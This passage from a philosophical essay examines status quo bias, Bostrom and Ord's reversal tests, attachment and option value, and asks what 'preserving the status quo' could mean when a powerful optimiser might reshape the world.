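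Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to detect status quo bias. Suppose someone thinks that safely raising human intelligence would make the world worse. We then ask whether lowering it would make the world better. If they think that lowering it would also make the world worse, they are treating today's level as a local optimum. Few possible levels of intelligence are likely to be local optima, so they need to explain why today's level is one. If they can't, we should suspect status quo bias.

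There can be good reasons to keep things as they are. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of switching might justify keeping the United States off the metric system. They also accept that making everyone four inches taller might not be worth the trouble, since clothes, buildings and vehicles are designed for people's present heights.

The test is much weaker when the change is large. Suppose the best level of some feature is 53, today's level is 50, and value falls with distance from 53. Raising the feature by one level would help, but moving it ten levels in either direction would do harm, since it would end up 7 or 13 levels from the best. Someone who rejects both ten-level changes is right, even though today's level isn't optimal. Bostrom and Ord note in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wider range is more likely to contain a local optimum.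 The test therefore does little to answer people who fear that an optimiser will move the world far from its present state, though it seriously challenges those who resist small improvements.

Nebel thinks attachment can partly meet the challenge. More intelligence and less intelligence might both disrupt ways of life that people have reason to preserve, so either change could be worse than none. But he says the benefits of greater intelligence might outweigh that reason. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord need to modify the test, that they overlook one way of meeting its burden of proof, and that it is useful in fewer cases than they think.

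A sceptic can answer that Nebel's explanation has the same source as status quo bias, and *Against Conservatism About Value* argues that the principle just turns that bias into a theory. This objection weakens the evidence from intuitions about statues and old colleges. It seems much less convincing in Job's case, since hardly anyone thinks parents are making a mistake if they wouldn't exchange their children for better ones.

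Nebel himself warns that people may use the principle to excuse a bias that goes well beyond what it justifies, especially where the status quo includes injustice. Ancient Egypt had both the pyramids and slavery, and he thinks that ending injustice usually matters more than preserving the valuable things that come with it.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to take account of costs and risks that the simpler test leaves open. With made-up numbers, it runs as follows:

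1. Average intelligence is 100 on some scale. A poison gets into the water supply and will lower it to 90, but doctors can offset this with a safe treatment that permanently adds 10. Most people would use the treatment to keep the average at 100.
2. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, so the average will rise to 110. People could stay at 100 by poisoning the water again, but almost everyone would think that absurd.
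3. If it is good to let the average rise from 100 to 110, there is a strong case that using the treatment would have been good even if there had never been any poison.

The example separates two meanings of "status quo", the present level of intelligence and what happens if nobody intervenes. When the poison arrives, keeping the status quo means keeping intelligence at its present level. When the poison goes away, most people don't intervene, and they let the level rise. Someone who opposes the treatment when there is no poison can appeal to both meanings, because without treatment the level stays the same and nobody has to do anything.

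The argument has a gap, though, because refusing to poison the water shows only that people prefer the rise to the poison. Suppose that a world at 100 is worth 100, a world at 110 is worth 98, and any way of preventing the rise loses 5 in value. Accepting the rise is then better than preventing it, which would leave only 95, but people still shouldn't have caused it, because the world was worth 100 before. To close the gap, we have to imagine that they could prevent the rise without losing anything of value.

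Many people would probably still let the rise in intelligence happen. This is a problem for anyone who opposes the treatment out of attachment, since the rise would disrupt existing ways of life whatever caused it. The most likely explanation is that people aren't very attached to a particular level of intelligence. But this doesn't show that they are any less attached to particular people and places.

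### If the distant state were good

Suppose people knew for certain that an optimiser would take the world to a distant state that was better by their own values, even after counting the loss of every useful arrangement it would remove. The arguments from ignorance and irreversibility would then give no reason to preserve the present, but attachment to it still would, because attachment doesn't depend on the replacement being worse.

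The argument from irreversibility doesn't require distant states to be mostly bad, either. With the dam's gains and losses, waiting is the best choice when the chance of a good result is between 10% and 87.5%. Below 10%, the planners should abandon the dam, since further study would cost more than its expected gain. If the possible loss is 8,000 instead of 8, waiting beats building now unless success is more than 99.98% likely. Option value therefore matters most when people don't know whether a distant state is good and a mistake would be terrible.

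The argument from ignorance lies in between. It requires people's present arrangements to be better than they look, but it doesn't require a claim about most distant states. If institutions survived by chance, or served only the people who built them, a possible hidden purpose would be a poor reason for everyone else to keep them.

Whether attachment to the present is enough reason to keep it depends on how much better the alternative is. Suppose the present gets extra weight equal to its whole value, so only a world more than twice as good should replace it. If value is linear in the quantity of goods, a distant state with 10¹⁰ times as many goods easily meets that standard. If value is bounded and follows x/(x + 1), where x is the quantity of goods and the present has x = 1, the extra weight raises the present's value from 1/2 to 1. The distant state's value is just under 1, so the present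 should be kept, though by a tiny margin.

But attachment is a reason not to *replace* things, and much of the value people miss by staying near the present lies in places where they would not have to replace anything. For example, people could leave the whole Milky Way untouched and still use almost all the resources they could reach.

### What would people be preserving?

"Preserve the status quo" can mean freezing the world in its present state, letting it continue on its present course, or keeping people able to notice and correct mistakes. These can require opposite actions.

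| Situation | Freeze the state | Continue the course | Keep correction open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disease is dying out | keep it going | let it die out | let it die out |
| A language is losing its last speakers | keep it in daily use | let it disappear | record it so that people can revive it |
| Voters are about to abolish elections for good | stop them | let them | stop them |

Freezing the world takes a great deal of optimisation, even though it sounds like the most modest option. Suppose that each day, each feature in the world with ten features is equally likely to rise by one level, fall by one level or stay the same. The chance that all ten stay the same is one in 59,049. Keeping them all fixed for a day therefore takes about 16 bits of KL divergence from ordinary behaviour, and keeping them fixed for a year takes about 5,800 bits. Choosing the best of this world's 10²⁰ states takes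 only about 66 bits.

The figure is so high partly because freezing the world fixes its state on every day of the year. Letting the world change and restoring it on the last day would take only about 53 bits. But in the real world, nobody can bring back a person who has died or a forest that has burned, so an agent with this goal would have to intervene constantly, stopping children from growing up, preventing inventions and holding every coastline in place. The world at its maximum would have features very close to those of the present, but people's lives would be very different.

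Attachment to existing things also doesn't support keeping them exactly as they are. Pugh and colleagues quote Cohen's wish that his Oxford college, All Souls, should remain *what* it is, though not exactly *as* it is. The college has installed electricity without losing its identity, but a glass tower in the middle of its main quadrangle would damage that identity, even if building it took a century. Pugh and colleagues add that drugs to extend life would change human beings to conserve something valuable about them. According to Bader, Cohen's concern even covers things that don't exist yet, provided they will exist whatever we choose.

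Continuing on the present course leaves room for such changes, and it is close to the baseline that worked best for the robot sharing a house with a decorator. But if people are already heading towards a war, or towards building an optimiser with the wrong goal, staying on that course won't protect what they care about.

Keeping it possible to correct mistakes fits the arguments from ignorance and irreversibility best, because people can then learn what existing arrangements are for and act on what they learn. It also fits the political theorist Michael Freeden's definition of conservatism, used in *Conservatism, Epistemology, Risk and Mind*, as aiming to make change safe but not necessarily to eliminate it. A society could still change enormously by tackling one problem after another, which Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, calls perhaps the most straightforward route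 to reform.

Even so, people can't keep every option open. Building a hospital on a field uses up the field, and teaching children one language well may leave no time for another. Under Arrow and Fisher's argument, an option is worth keeping only if people might later learn something that would make them want to use it. The argument therefore gives a reason to keep the power to vote, which people may well want back if they lose it, but little reason to keep a disease, which nobody is likely to want back.
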